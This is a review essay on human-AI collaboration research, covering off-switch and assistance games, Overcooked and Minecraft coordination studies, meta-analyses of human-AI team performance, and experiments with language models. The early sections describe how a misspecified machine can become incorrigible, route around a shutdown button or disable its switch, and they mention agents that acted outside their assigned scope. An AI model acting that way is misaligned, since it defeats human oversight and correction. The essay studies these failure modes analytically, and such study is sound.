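$$20(1-e)(1-p) - 10\,e\,p$$

The first term is the harm she prevents and the second is the benefit she blocks by mistake. When *p* is 0.95, she prevents 0.8 of harm and blocks 1.9 of benefit, a net loss of 1.1. With these stakes and a 20 per cent error rate, asking her is the best option only when *p* is between 1/3 and 8/9. Below that range the system should drop the idea, and above it the system should go ahead without asking. At a *p* of 0.95, asking would be worthwhile only if she erred less than about 9.5 per cent of the time.

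The machine's deference therefore depends on how uncertain it is about what she wants and how reliably she tells it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out well or badly. A machine that is certain of her wishes will defer only if she never errs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model several kinds of imperfect human and also find that a machine will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

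By the same arithmetic, if she approves every request, asking is worth as much as acting. In the first case that is −2, so the system would do better to stop by itself than to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, rather than at a flat rate. In their model, a human who can recognise a bad outcome is therefore more useful in serious cases than the table suggests. This assumption may be too generous to a tired person with hundreds of requests to approve. Their example of an unreliable human is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

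If a developer responds by making the machine very uncertain about everything, it will always ask, even when asking does more harm than good. When the machine is rightly 95 per cent sure, each question to the human who errs loses 1.1 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows more steeply when the machine has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use.

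Their model also assumes that the human is the machine's only source of information about the goal. If the machine could learn what she wants another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who see different things. If the machine sees nothing relevant that the human doesn't, it can always defer without loss. If her observations add nothing to the machine's, the pair has an optimal strategy in which the machine never defers. This is a difficulty for anyone who relies on deference as AI improves, because a machine that observes more than its user has less to learn from her veto, and the main thing she can still contribute may be knowledge of her own wishes.

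### A wrong model of the person

Acting without asking serves the patient better if the system's probability estimate of 0.95 is correct. If the true probability is 0.6, acting yields −2 on average instead of the 8.5 the system calculated, while asking would have yielded 3.2. The model doesn't protect against this error because the machine uses the same wrong estimate to decide whether to ask.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turns this into a formal objection (CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). In his example, an action is worth 2 − 52*θ* to the human, where *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so she gets either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is worth 1. In 90 per cent of cases the machine has the right formula. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer's sign error makes it use 2 + 52*θ*, so a loss of 50 looks like a gain of 54. The faulty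 machine is still uncertain about *θ*, but the action looks better than the alternative at either value, so nothing the human does can change its choice. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the machine values shutting down at 0 and the action at 2 or 54.

The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, so the human's expected payoff is negative whatever she does. The machine's uncertainty covers the value of *θ* but not the formula, which contains the error.

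Carey then considers some repairs. If the developer hard-codes the machine to shut down on command, the human can earn an average of 0.9. But if the machine can reach its goal by a route that avoids the button, the faulty version takes that route and the human can again expect to lose. A large reward for shutting down makes even the sound machine shut down, so it achieves nothing. Compensating the machine for whatever it would lose by shutting down works if the machine loses a little by avoiding the button, but fails if it gains a little.

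Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small verified module working correctly, rather than on the machine's whole model of human goals being right. Such a module is a restriction in the sense used here, since it limits the machine's autonomy whatever the machine has inferred about those goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed wrongly specified models as future work. Carey's objection doesn't disprove their theorem, but the theorem can't replace a working stop button.

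The machine can also misread the person's behaviour. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how this can make a robot impossible to correct even in a simple building game. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and the human wants one of two shapes. For her shape, the next block must go at the side. For the other shape, it can go at the side or on top. A robot that reads her actions literally treats a block at the side as only weak evidence, because someone who wanted the other shape would place it there half the time. If *b* is the probability the robot first gave to her shape, it rises after her move to at most

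$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* is 0.25, the result is 0.4, still below one half, so the robot completes the wrong shape. The same happens whenever *b* starts below 1/3, however rational the robot assumes she is.

Their remedy is a robot that treats her action as a message. If she had wanted the other shape, she would have done better to put the block on top, where its meaning would be clear, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the first shape. One worry is that such robots may fail with people who are not trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that this way of interpreting actions gives people more control over the result even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate. They proved their results for a special class of games and checked them in simulated block-building, so how real users would behave is still unknown. Their reply also does not answer Carey's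 objection, because their robot still needs the right list of possible goals.

### Several people, and a goal that training must supply

The basic game has one human, but a hospital scheduling system has many patients, and moving one forward may move another back. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's rewards. Each person then has a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose two people share the office-supplies robot. One values a paperclip at 0.4 and a staple at 0.6, and the other values them at 0.8 and 0.2. The best choice is 90 paperclips, worth 36 to the first person and 72 to the second. If the first convinces the robot that she cares only about staples, it makes 90 staples. She then gets 54, but the total falls from 108 to 72.

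Fickinger and colleagues note that impossibility theorems from the study of voting apply here. A second paper of theirs, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), cites Gibbard's theorem. Roughly, any method of choosing among three or more outcomes can be manipulated unless it gives one person all the power or leaves some of the decision to chance. The paper offers a partial answer. People first do some work for themselves while the robot watches, so anyone who wants to mislead it has to do work she doesn't value. If people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions, their work reveals what they want. That condition becomes harder to meet as machines do more of the work. In the office-supplies example, the human makes 2 items and the robot up to 100, so she would lose very little by giving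 a false demonstration compared with what she could gain.

Another objection is that the theory assumes a shared reward, whereas a developer has to produce one by training, and the training signal may differ from what the user wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup together. A human partner disliked onions and collected only tomatoes. The AI partner had been trained with other AI agents to score well, but never with a partner who had this preference. It added onions anyway, and the mixed soups were worth nothing.

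Chatbots have a similar problem. Developers commonly train them on human ratings of their answers, and Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that this can reward answers that fool the rater. This training also gives the chatbot little reason to ask what the user meant. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and at each step an AI agent either acts or asks. In that model the agent's willingness to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, not from built-in uncertainty about the human's goals. Training can therefore fail to produce deference, and in 2026 some AI agents did act outside the scope their developers had assigned. Supporters of assistance games can answer that this is a reason to train machines on the game itself, which Laidlaw and colleagues have tried.

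### What coordination needs besides a shared goal

Two players can share a goal perfectly and still not know who should do what. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor both want to get past, but they may keep stepping to the same side. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why it is safe for an AI to assume that a human will play ideally in competition but not in cooperation. In their competitive example, the AI plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, it expects her to choose the best joint option, worth 8, and when she makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result available.

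Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argue in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that team members must be able to predict and direct each other. They must also maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that each can rely on the other to share. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) use the ways a person and a robot depend on each other in a task to work out what each must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. An off switch lets a person direct a machine only crudely, because it gives her one command and no way to say what she would have preferred.

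Experiments on shared control, in which a person and a machine steer a device together, show what happens when these properties are missing. In a 12-user test described in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), participants complained that one robot system "often resisted their inputs", a failure of directability. Another kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal. Eleven participants preferred the new system under test, and one preferred to control the robot without help.

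One remedy is to vary the amount of help with the machine's confidence. The system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) kept its assistance level at about 0.28 while the user's intention was unclear and raised it to about 0.74 as its confidence grew. The interface also displayed the inferred goal and the assistance level, so the user could notice a wrong guess early. The off-switch game leads to a similar rule, except that the machine in that game can only act or wait and has no option to help a little.

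Common ground takes time to develop, and it may not develop equally on both sides. In the Overcooked experiments reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of humans improved over successive rounds as they worked out a shared strategy. When people played with an AI, they tended to take over delivering the dishes and leave the onions to the AI, but the team's performance did not change.

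### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built their simplified version of Overcooked to test coordination. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both receive 20 points for each delivery. The five kitchens create different problems, such as a passage where the cooks collide or a counter they must pass ingredients across.

The main comparison was between agents trained only with AI partners, including copies of themselves, and an agent trained with a model of human play. The model imitated people recorded playing together in about 16 games per kitchen. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two, and its overall advantage was statistically significant.

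The agents trained with copies of themselves developed fixed habits. In one kitchen they expected everyone to walk round the ring in a particular direction, and they kept colliding with human partners until the human gave way. In another they used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while the human filled the bottom one. Human players partly compensated by learning these habits and working round them, which may be why the differences were smaller with real people than in simulation. A team can therefore score well even when the person is doing most of the adapting.

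By the standard that Steyvers and colleagues used, a mixed pair should beat both two humans and two machines. In some Overcooked kitchens, a human paired with the human-trained agent did beat two humans. But *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a more recent Overcooked study with 40 participants, found that human-AI pairs generally scored lower than AI-AI pairs, and attributed this to differences in the participants' experience of the game. Overcooked is a good test of whether an agent can work with a person, but not of whether the person is needed.

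Carroll and colleagues also raised a doubt about their own explanation. An agent might not need a model of humans if it trained in enough different situations, and they suggested training a single agent on many kitchens. Jha and colleagues later found that training in varied kitchens did help an agent work with people, even if it trained only with itself. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined varied partners and varied kitchens. They trained a group of agents on many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to cook with all of them while predicting what would happen next. To predict this well, an agent has to anticipate its partner.

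In the human study, 73 participants played short games with six types of agent in random order, in two of the original kitchens. The new agent earned the highest average score, and participants rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It had never trained in those two kitchens, whereas four of the other five agents had trained specifically in each one. No agent in the study had trained on recordings of people, so varied AI partners and kitchens can partly replace human data. But the participants all wanted soup, so the test could not show whether the agent would notice a partner with a different goal.

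### AssistanceZero

AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues tested in the building game Minecraft, addresses that harder problem. The assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

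A standard training method failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a separate search procedure uses these estimates to compare possible actions. In simulation, this assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the simulated human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3 per cent and barely reduced the simulated human's building actions.

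Sixteen people then each built the same house once alone and once with each of three helpers, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two blocks it had placed wrongly, it removed other wrong blocks itself.

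The experiment also bears on the objection about wrong models of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of human behaviour in training. Those that treated people as efficient planners predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The best ones combined planning with imitation of recorded play from only five people. An imperfect model can therefore still produce a useful assistant, at least where a mistake means only one misplaced block.

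The Minecraft task gives the pair an advantage that many real tasks lack. Only the human knows the plan, so each member has something the other needs, like the participants who could see a photograph of the house when they estimated its price. A doctor and an X-ray system looking at the same image may have no such difference in information. The game also has an exact score, but there is none for the hospital patient's wishes about her scan. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the method to train language models, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the task was done. The judge would supply the shared reward, so any error it made would become part of the assistant's goal.

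## Laboratory experiments with advice from predictive systems

In most laboratory tests of human-AI teams, an AI system predicts a label or a number, and then a person makes the decision. This setup is closer to the X-ray example than to the Minecraft game, where only the human knew the plan.

### The average of 370 comparisons

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled many such experiments in their 2024 meta-analysis. They began with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported 106 experiments. To qualify, a paper had to give scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several versions of a task or system, so the papers yielded 370 comparisons.

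One experiment might measure accuracy and another the error in a price estimate, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g:

$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{team}-\bar{x}_{baseline}}{s}$$

The two *x̄* terms are average scores, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, and *J* is a correction that matters mainly in small samples. A positive *g* means the team did better than the comparison.

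The average human-AI team performed worse than the better of its two members (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than the human alone (*g* = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). If the scores in an experiment had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score 2.3 points below its better member and 6.4 points above the human alone. The estimated gain over humans alone may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the comparison with the better member.

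The average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace, because nearly 98 per cent of the variation in the results comes from something other than sampling error. In the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the human-AI team beat the better of the two working alone in 140, or 44 per cent. The selection rule also excluded tasks that a person or a machine cannot do alone, where a partnership might be most valuable.

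### Which member was better alone

| Comparisons | Number | Team against better member | Team against human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | 0.52 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.40 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |

In a decision task, participants choose from a list or give a number, and in a creation task they produce an open-ended answer, such as a piece of text. The result for creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and its interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero, so it does not establish complementarity. However, the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

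The split by relative ability is much larger. Teams gained when the human was the better member and lost when the AI was. (When the human is better, both columns compare the team with the human, so the 0.46 and 0.40 ought to match. They differ because of how the statistical model pools the studies. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed those 121 comparisons separately, both came to 0.39.)

The AI was better than the human in two thirds of the comparisons, which largely explains the negative average. Weighting −0.54 and +0.46 by the number of comparisons gives −0.21, close to the overall result. With equal numbers of each kind, the same rough calculation would give −0.04. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers happened to study, and it would probably fall if they repeated the same tasks with stronger systems and changed nothing else.

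Results improved from 2020 to 2023. The average effect of combining humans with AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.56 for papers from 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, notes that the 2022 and 2023 studies show no overall effect in either direction. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have begun designing studies to bring out complementarity.

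Their other figures suggest a less encouraging explanation, which is that the later experiments may simply have used AI systems that were weaker relative to their human partners. Between 2020 and 2022 the teams' advantage over humans alone hardly changed (0.64 and 0.58), while their result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82.

### Birds and hotel reviews

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks that used the same interface, the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI.

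| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The human-AI team was better at naming birds than either the human or the AI alone, but at spotting fake reviews it fell four percentage points short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This can be checked against the original experiment.

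Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people online for these two tasks and a third, labelling satellite images. They wrote the AI's answers themselves, so they controlled where it failed. Each participant saw 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items from one difficult group and 1 of 5 from another. Its overall accuracy was 73 per cent (22 of 30), but the researchers told participants it was 90 per cent. In the bird task, the difficult groups were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers. In the review task, they were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

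Each task had three groups of about 25 people. One group worked without the AI, one saw its answers, and one saw its answers with a warning on each difficult item, for example that the model was only 20 per cent accurate on items of that type. Complementarity appeared only in the bird task, and only among people who saw the warnings. The team scores of 90 and 69 per cent fit the gains that Cabrera and colleagues report for the warned groups, so the example does not show how skilled people use advice without warnings.

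With ordinary advice, the bird participants were not significantly more accurate overall than people without the AI, and they were significantly less accurate on the woodpeckers. They could tell the two woodpeckers apart, but they accepted the AI's wrong answers. The warnings restored their accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, since these people were better than the AI and still trusted it on birds it got wrong. But the groups were small, and the interval for the warned group's overall gain is roughly 0 to 16 points.

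The people judging reviews failed in a different way. A review is either genuine or fake, so if a system is right only 20 per cent of the time on one type of review, reversing its answers makes them right 80 per cent of the time. Somebody who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer whenever a warning appeared would have got 26 out of 30 right (19 + 3 + 4), or 87 per cent, without reading any of them. The warned participants scored 69 per cent, and on the difficult reviews they did not differ significantly from people without the AI. Cabrera and colleagues think that participants didn't know whether to override an answer even when they knew it was probably wrong.

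The results for satellite images give the hypothesis some support. People alone were right about 90 per cent of the time, and Cabrera and colleagues report that participants spotted and corrected the AI's errors on these images without any warning. But people working with the AI did not significantly outperform people working alone, perhaps because the AI was right only 73 per cent of the time. Being much better than the AI at a task may help people judge its advice, but it may also mean they gain less from that advice.

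### The same behaviour can produce both results

The split by relative ability can arise even if skilled people judge advice no better than anyone else. The rates from the comparison with the hybrid confirmation tree illustrate this. People there accepted 34 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted them and kept 80 per cent of their own right answers.

At these rates, the doctor in the first X-ray example did worse than the system, which was right on 15 of their 25 disagreements while she was right on 10. If she were right on 15 and the system on 10, she would settle 0.34 × 10 + 0.80 × 15 = 15.4 correctly, slightly more than the 15 she would have got alone. The same way of treating advice can therefore leave the team worse or better than its better member.

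This happens because she usually keeps her own answer, which does little harm when she is the better member and a lot when she is not. It follows from the correction condition described earlier, with the person's habits held fixed. The gain in the second case is only 0.4 of a reading, so the arithmetic may not fully explain the +0.46 that Vaccaro and colleagues found, and real skill at judging advice may also contribute.

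Evidence from professionals also counts against a simple link between skill and judgement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. In the meta-analysis, the average *g* relative to the better member of the human-AI pair was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

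Green and Chen's participants failed to evaluate the algorithm's accuracy or adjust their reliance on it. The warned participants in the bird experiment did adjust their reliance when they had specific information about the AI's weak points and knew enough about birds to use it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, therefore overstates Green and Chen's result when it says they proved people unable to evaluate an algorithm's accuracy or adjust their reliance on it.

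*Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested human-AI teams on cases unlike those the AI learned from, where a person might be expected to help most. The study used three difficult tasks, and the teams still did not outperform the AI alone.

### Explanations, confidence and feedback

Many researchers have tried to improve reliance by showing people more about each answer, such as the system's reasons or confidence. In the meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference. Compared with their better member alone, teams had an average *g* of −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. Teams with a confidence display averaged −0.12, and those without one −0.29. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into these features and more into how to divide the task between people and AI.

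Another possibility is that explanations help only when checking the answer takes less effort than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. If so, a mark on an X-ray showing where the system sees a fracture might help a doctor, because she can look at the spot, while a list of the numerical factors behind the prediction might not, because checking them could take longer than reading the image.

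Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, propose a different condition, that people have an opportunity to learn. They went back to the 74 papers and recorded whether participants had one. In the typical study, people did about 30 items in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answer after each decision. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback. An explanation gives a person a reason to trust or doubt an answer, but without feedback she can't find out whether such reasons tend to go with right answers.

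| Conditions | Average *g* against better member | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The difference between studies with and without feedback is largest when the AI explained its answers, and there is no clear difference when it did not. If feedback caused this pattern, explanations have a poor record partly because experiments without feedback gave people no way to learn from the explanations.

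That has not been shown, because none of the 74 studies varied feedback within a single experiment. The studies also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Berger and colleagues adjusted, one at a time, for the other features Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but an unrecorded difference could still explain it. The +0.30 estimate is based on 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. The two teams also seem to have counted explanations differently, since Vaccaro and colleagues list 142 comparisons with explanations and the figures in the re-analysis add up to 172.

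A simple, direct test would randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither, and compare their later decisions as well as their overall average. Later decisions matter because those made while people are still learning lower the average. Only three of the ten feedback studies examined how people's use of the AI changed over time. In the study by Cabrera and colleagues, which gave no outcome feedback, the accuracy of people who saw warnings rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each review and 0.3 with each bird picture. Thirty items may therefore be too few to show how well a team can eventually do.

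Even a positive result might not transfer to every workplace. Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps when it is accurate and prompt, but that delayed or unreliable feedback hinders learning. A doctor who misses a fracture may not find out for weeks, if ever. A hospital could provide the missing feedback by having staff practise on old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, but it would have to repeat this whenever a new version of the system failed on different kinds of cases.

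### Making people think first

Another approach is to interrupt people's automatic acceptance of AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", an idea borrowed from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a scheduled pause makes people reconsider a decision. An AI interface can do this by making the user wait for the advice or commit to an answer before seeing it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of the method in AI-assisted writing, reports that forcing in the 2021 study reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

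Later attempts have had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations in an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The methods were especially ineffective among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. In another experiment, showing people only part of the AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better.

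A method can also reduce over-reliance without achieving complementarity. In the earlier example of 25 disagreements, the AI was right on 15 and the person on 10. If a forcing method makes her 10 percentage points less likely to accept any advice, on average she avoids one error but loses 1.5 right answers. The team does slightly worse, even though the method would look successful in a study that measured only over-reliance.

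This matters for safety rules that require people to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's advice. Such a rule may be worthwhile where accepting wrong advice is much more harmful than rejecting correct advice. Where the two errors are about equally serious and the machine is usually more accurate than the person, the rule could lead to more mistakes.

### Who has the last word

In over 95 per cent of the human-AI systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI, so the results are mostly about this way of working together. Only three experiments divided the task between the human and the AI in advance.

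In a 2021 study by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists told an AI system which features of a patient's case mattered, and the system then produced the assessment. The therapists alone were right 75 per cent of the time, the AI without their input 87 per cent, and the combination 93 per cent. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) used a form of deferral, in which an AI classified the images on which its confidence was higher than it predicted a person's would be, and passed the rest to people. Together they were right 84 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for people alone and 75 per cent for the AI alone.

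Advice usually fails to produce complementarity when the AI performs better than the person, as it did in both experiments. Both also gave the person a limited part in the work without a veto over every answer. A rule requiring human approval of every answer would forbid deferral, and it could also remove the advantage of the therapists' arrangement if the therapists began overruling correct assessments.

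In the third experiment, by Lai and colleagues (2022), an AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's unedited drafts (4.7) but worse than summaries people wrote from scratch (5.8). Dividing the work can therefore fail too, in this case because the AI was worse at the task but wrote the first draft, and people did not fully fix it. Across the three experiments, the average *g* was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show that dividing the work helps in general.

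The meta-analysis is also limited because it ends in June 2023 and few of its experiments involved generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and again found that teams did worse than their better member alone (*g* = −0.35). Teams that divided the work did better than those that didn't, but this too is a comparison between different studies, so it can't show that dividing the work was the cause.

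## Experiments with language models and AI agents

A person who uses a language model usually has to describe the problem to it, and she gets back an argument or a plan instead of a label. Her description may leave out information, but she may also learn more from the answer than she would from a label. The results of five experiments on such joint work ranged from a clear gain to a heavy loss. None of the experiments compared unaided people, a model alone and a live team on equal terms. The newest model they paired with people was Gemini 3 Flash, a small, fast model from Google, so they cannot show how people would do with the strongest systems of autumn 2026.

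### Ordering stock

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a classroom experiment in which 69 people decided how many units of a fashion product to order each period. Players earned a fixed profit on each sale, paid to store unsold units, and lost sales when they ran out of stock. Each player's score was their profit divided by what they would have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over, so nobody could expect to reach a score of 1.

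Every player and AI system also had recommendations from conventional optimisation software. The software estimates average demand and its spread from past sales. It uses these estimates, the delivery time, and the relative costs of running out and overstocking to set a target stock level, then recommends an order that would bring stock up to the target, subject to a cap. It assumes that the pattern of demand doesn't change and that every order arrives on time. The players and the language model could improve on its recommendations by noticing when those assumptions had failed.

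| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the software | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the software | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the software and the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, advised by the software, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

To test for complementarity, Baek and colleagues count a person advised by the software as the human alone, and a language model advised by the software as the AI alone. Averaged over the game's three products, the team scored 0.534, about 10 per cent more than the 0.484 scored by the better of these two. Nobody played without the software, so the result shows complementarity between a person and a language model that both have it, and the experiment did not measure what an unaided person would have scored.

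The contributions of the person and the model partly overlapped. Adding a person to the software raised the score by 0.090 and adding the model raised it by 0.106, but adding both raised it by 0.158, about four fifths of the sum. The players' orders suggest why. Players departed from the model's advice mainly after sudden jumps in demand, when the season changed, and when deliveries went missing, all of which a language model can also detect but the software can't. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the software kept counting them as stock in transit. The model did not always detect the problem, and players corrected for it by ordering more.

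The AI baseline could also have been stronger. Baek and colleagues tested several ways of combining the model with the software on 1,320 stock problems, with no human players. When delivery times were fixed, the best method had the model forecast demand and the software calculate the order. It scored 0.537 on real sales data, against 0.525 when the model placed the orders itself. The players competed only against the arrangement in which the model placed the orders.

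### Who gained from the stock-ordering team

The average score of a team using an AI can beat both the players' average without it and the AI's own score, even if no player beats the higher of her solo score and the AI's. Suppose the AI scores 0.48 and two players score 0.30 and 0.60 alone, an average of 0.45. If the weaker player copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 0.48 and 0.60, an average of 0.54.

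Baek and colleagues therefore also use a stricter measure: a person's score with the AI minus her score alone or the AI's score, whichever is higher. Nobody played the same game both with and without the AI, so they could only estimate the average of this measure, by comparing different players. The average was 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022 for the three products, and only the first was clearly different from zero. The mean of the three is 0.019, less than half the overall gain of 0.050, so much of that gain could have come from weaker players following the AI and stronger ones ignoring it. A company would still welcome the extra profit, but it might get some of it more simply by finding out which of its buyers outperform the AI.

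Some players do seem to have gained by the stricter measure. Baek and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{a person gains}) \geq \max_t\,[F_a(t) - F_b(t)]$$

where *F*ₐ(*t*) is the share of people for whom the better of their own score and the AI's is at most *t*, and *F*_b(*t*) is the share who score at most *t* with the AI's help. If 70 per cent are at or below some score without joint work and only 40 per cent are with it, at least 30 per cent must have gained. The estimated minimum was 60 per cent for one product, 30 for another and 36 for the third. There were only about 20 players for each product and arrangement, however, and the method looks for the largest gap between two curves. Some gap will usually appear by chance in samples of that size, so the two lower figures are less secure than they look.

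### Checking published research

AI did not help people in an experiment on checking social science, even though people were better at the task than AI. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a published result by running the original code on the original data, look for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up. Thirty-three teams worked without AI, 35 used ChatGPT as they liked, and 35 had to let ChatGPT lead. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

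| Outcome | Without AI | Assisted by ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce it | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The 37 per cent is a score for people working with ChatGPT, not for the AI alone. Members of the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, the data or the code. They passed files to ChatGPT, asked it what to do, and ran its code on their own computers when it could not run the analysis itself. An AI agent that can open files and run programs itself might do much better, and Brodeur and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound. The lack of a true AI-only group matters less for judging the AI-assisted teams, which did not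 do significantly better than teams without AI on any of these outcomes.

Teams without ChatGPT already reproduced results 94 per cent of the time, so ChatGPT could do little to raise that rate. It had far more room to improve the search for errors, because the average team missed about 85 per cent of the errors known to the organisers. Yet after adjustment for differences between the teams, teams with ChatGPT found about one fewer major error each than teams without it (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 1.7).

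The evidence that ChatGPT made the search worse is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. The share of known errors missed did not differ significantly between teams with and without ChatGPT. Teams without AI that used Stata, a statistics program, found significantly more major errors than every other group, so they may account for much of the difference. The researchers became co-authors of the study regardless of how well they did, so some may have made less effort and relied more on ChatGPT.

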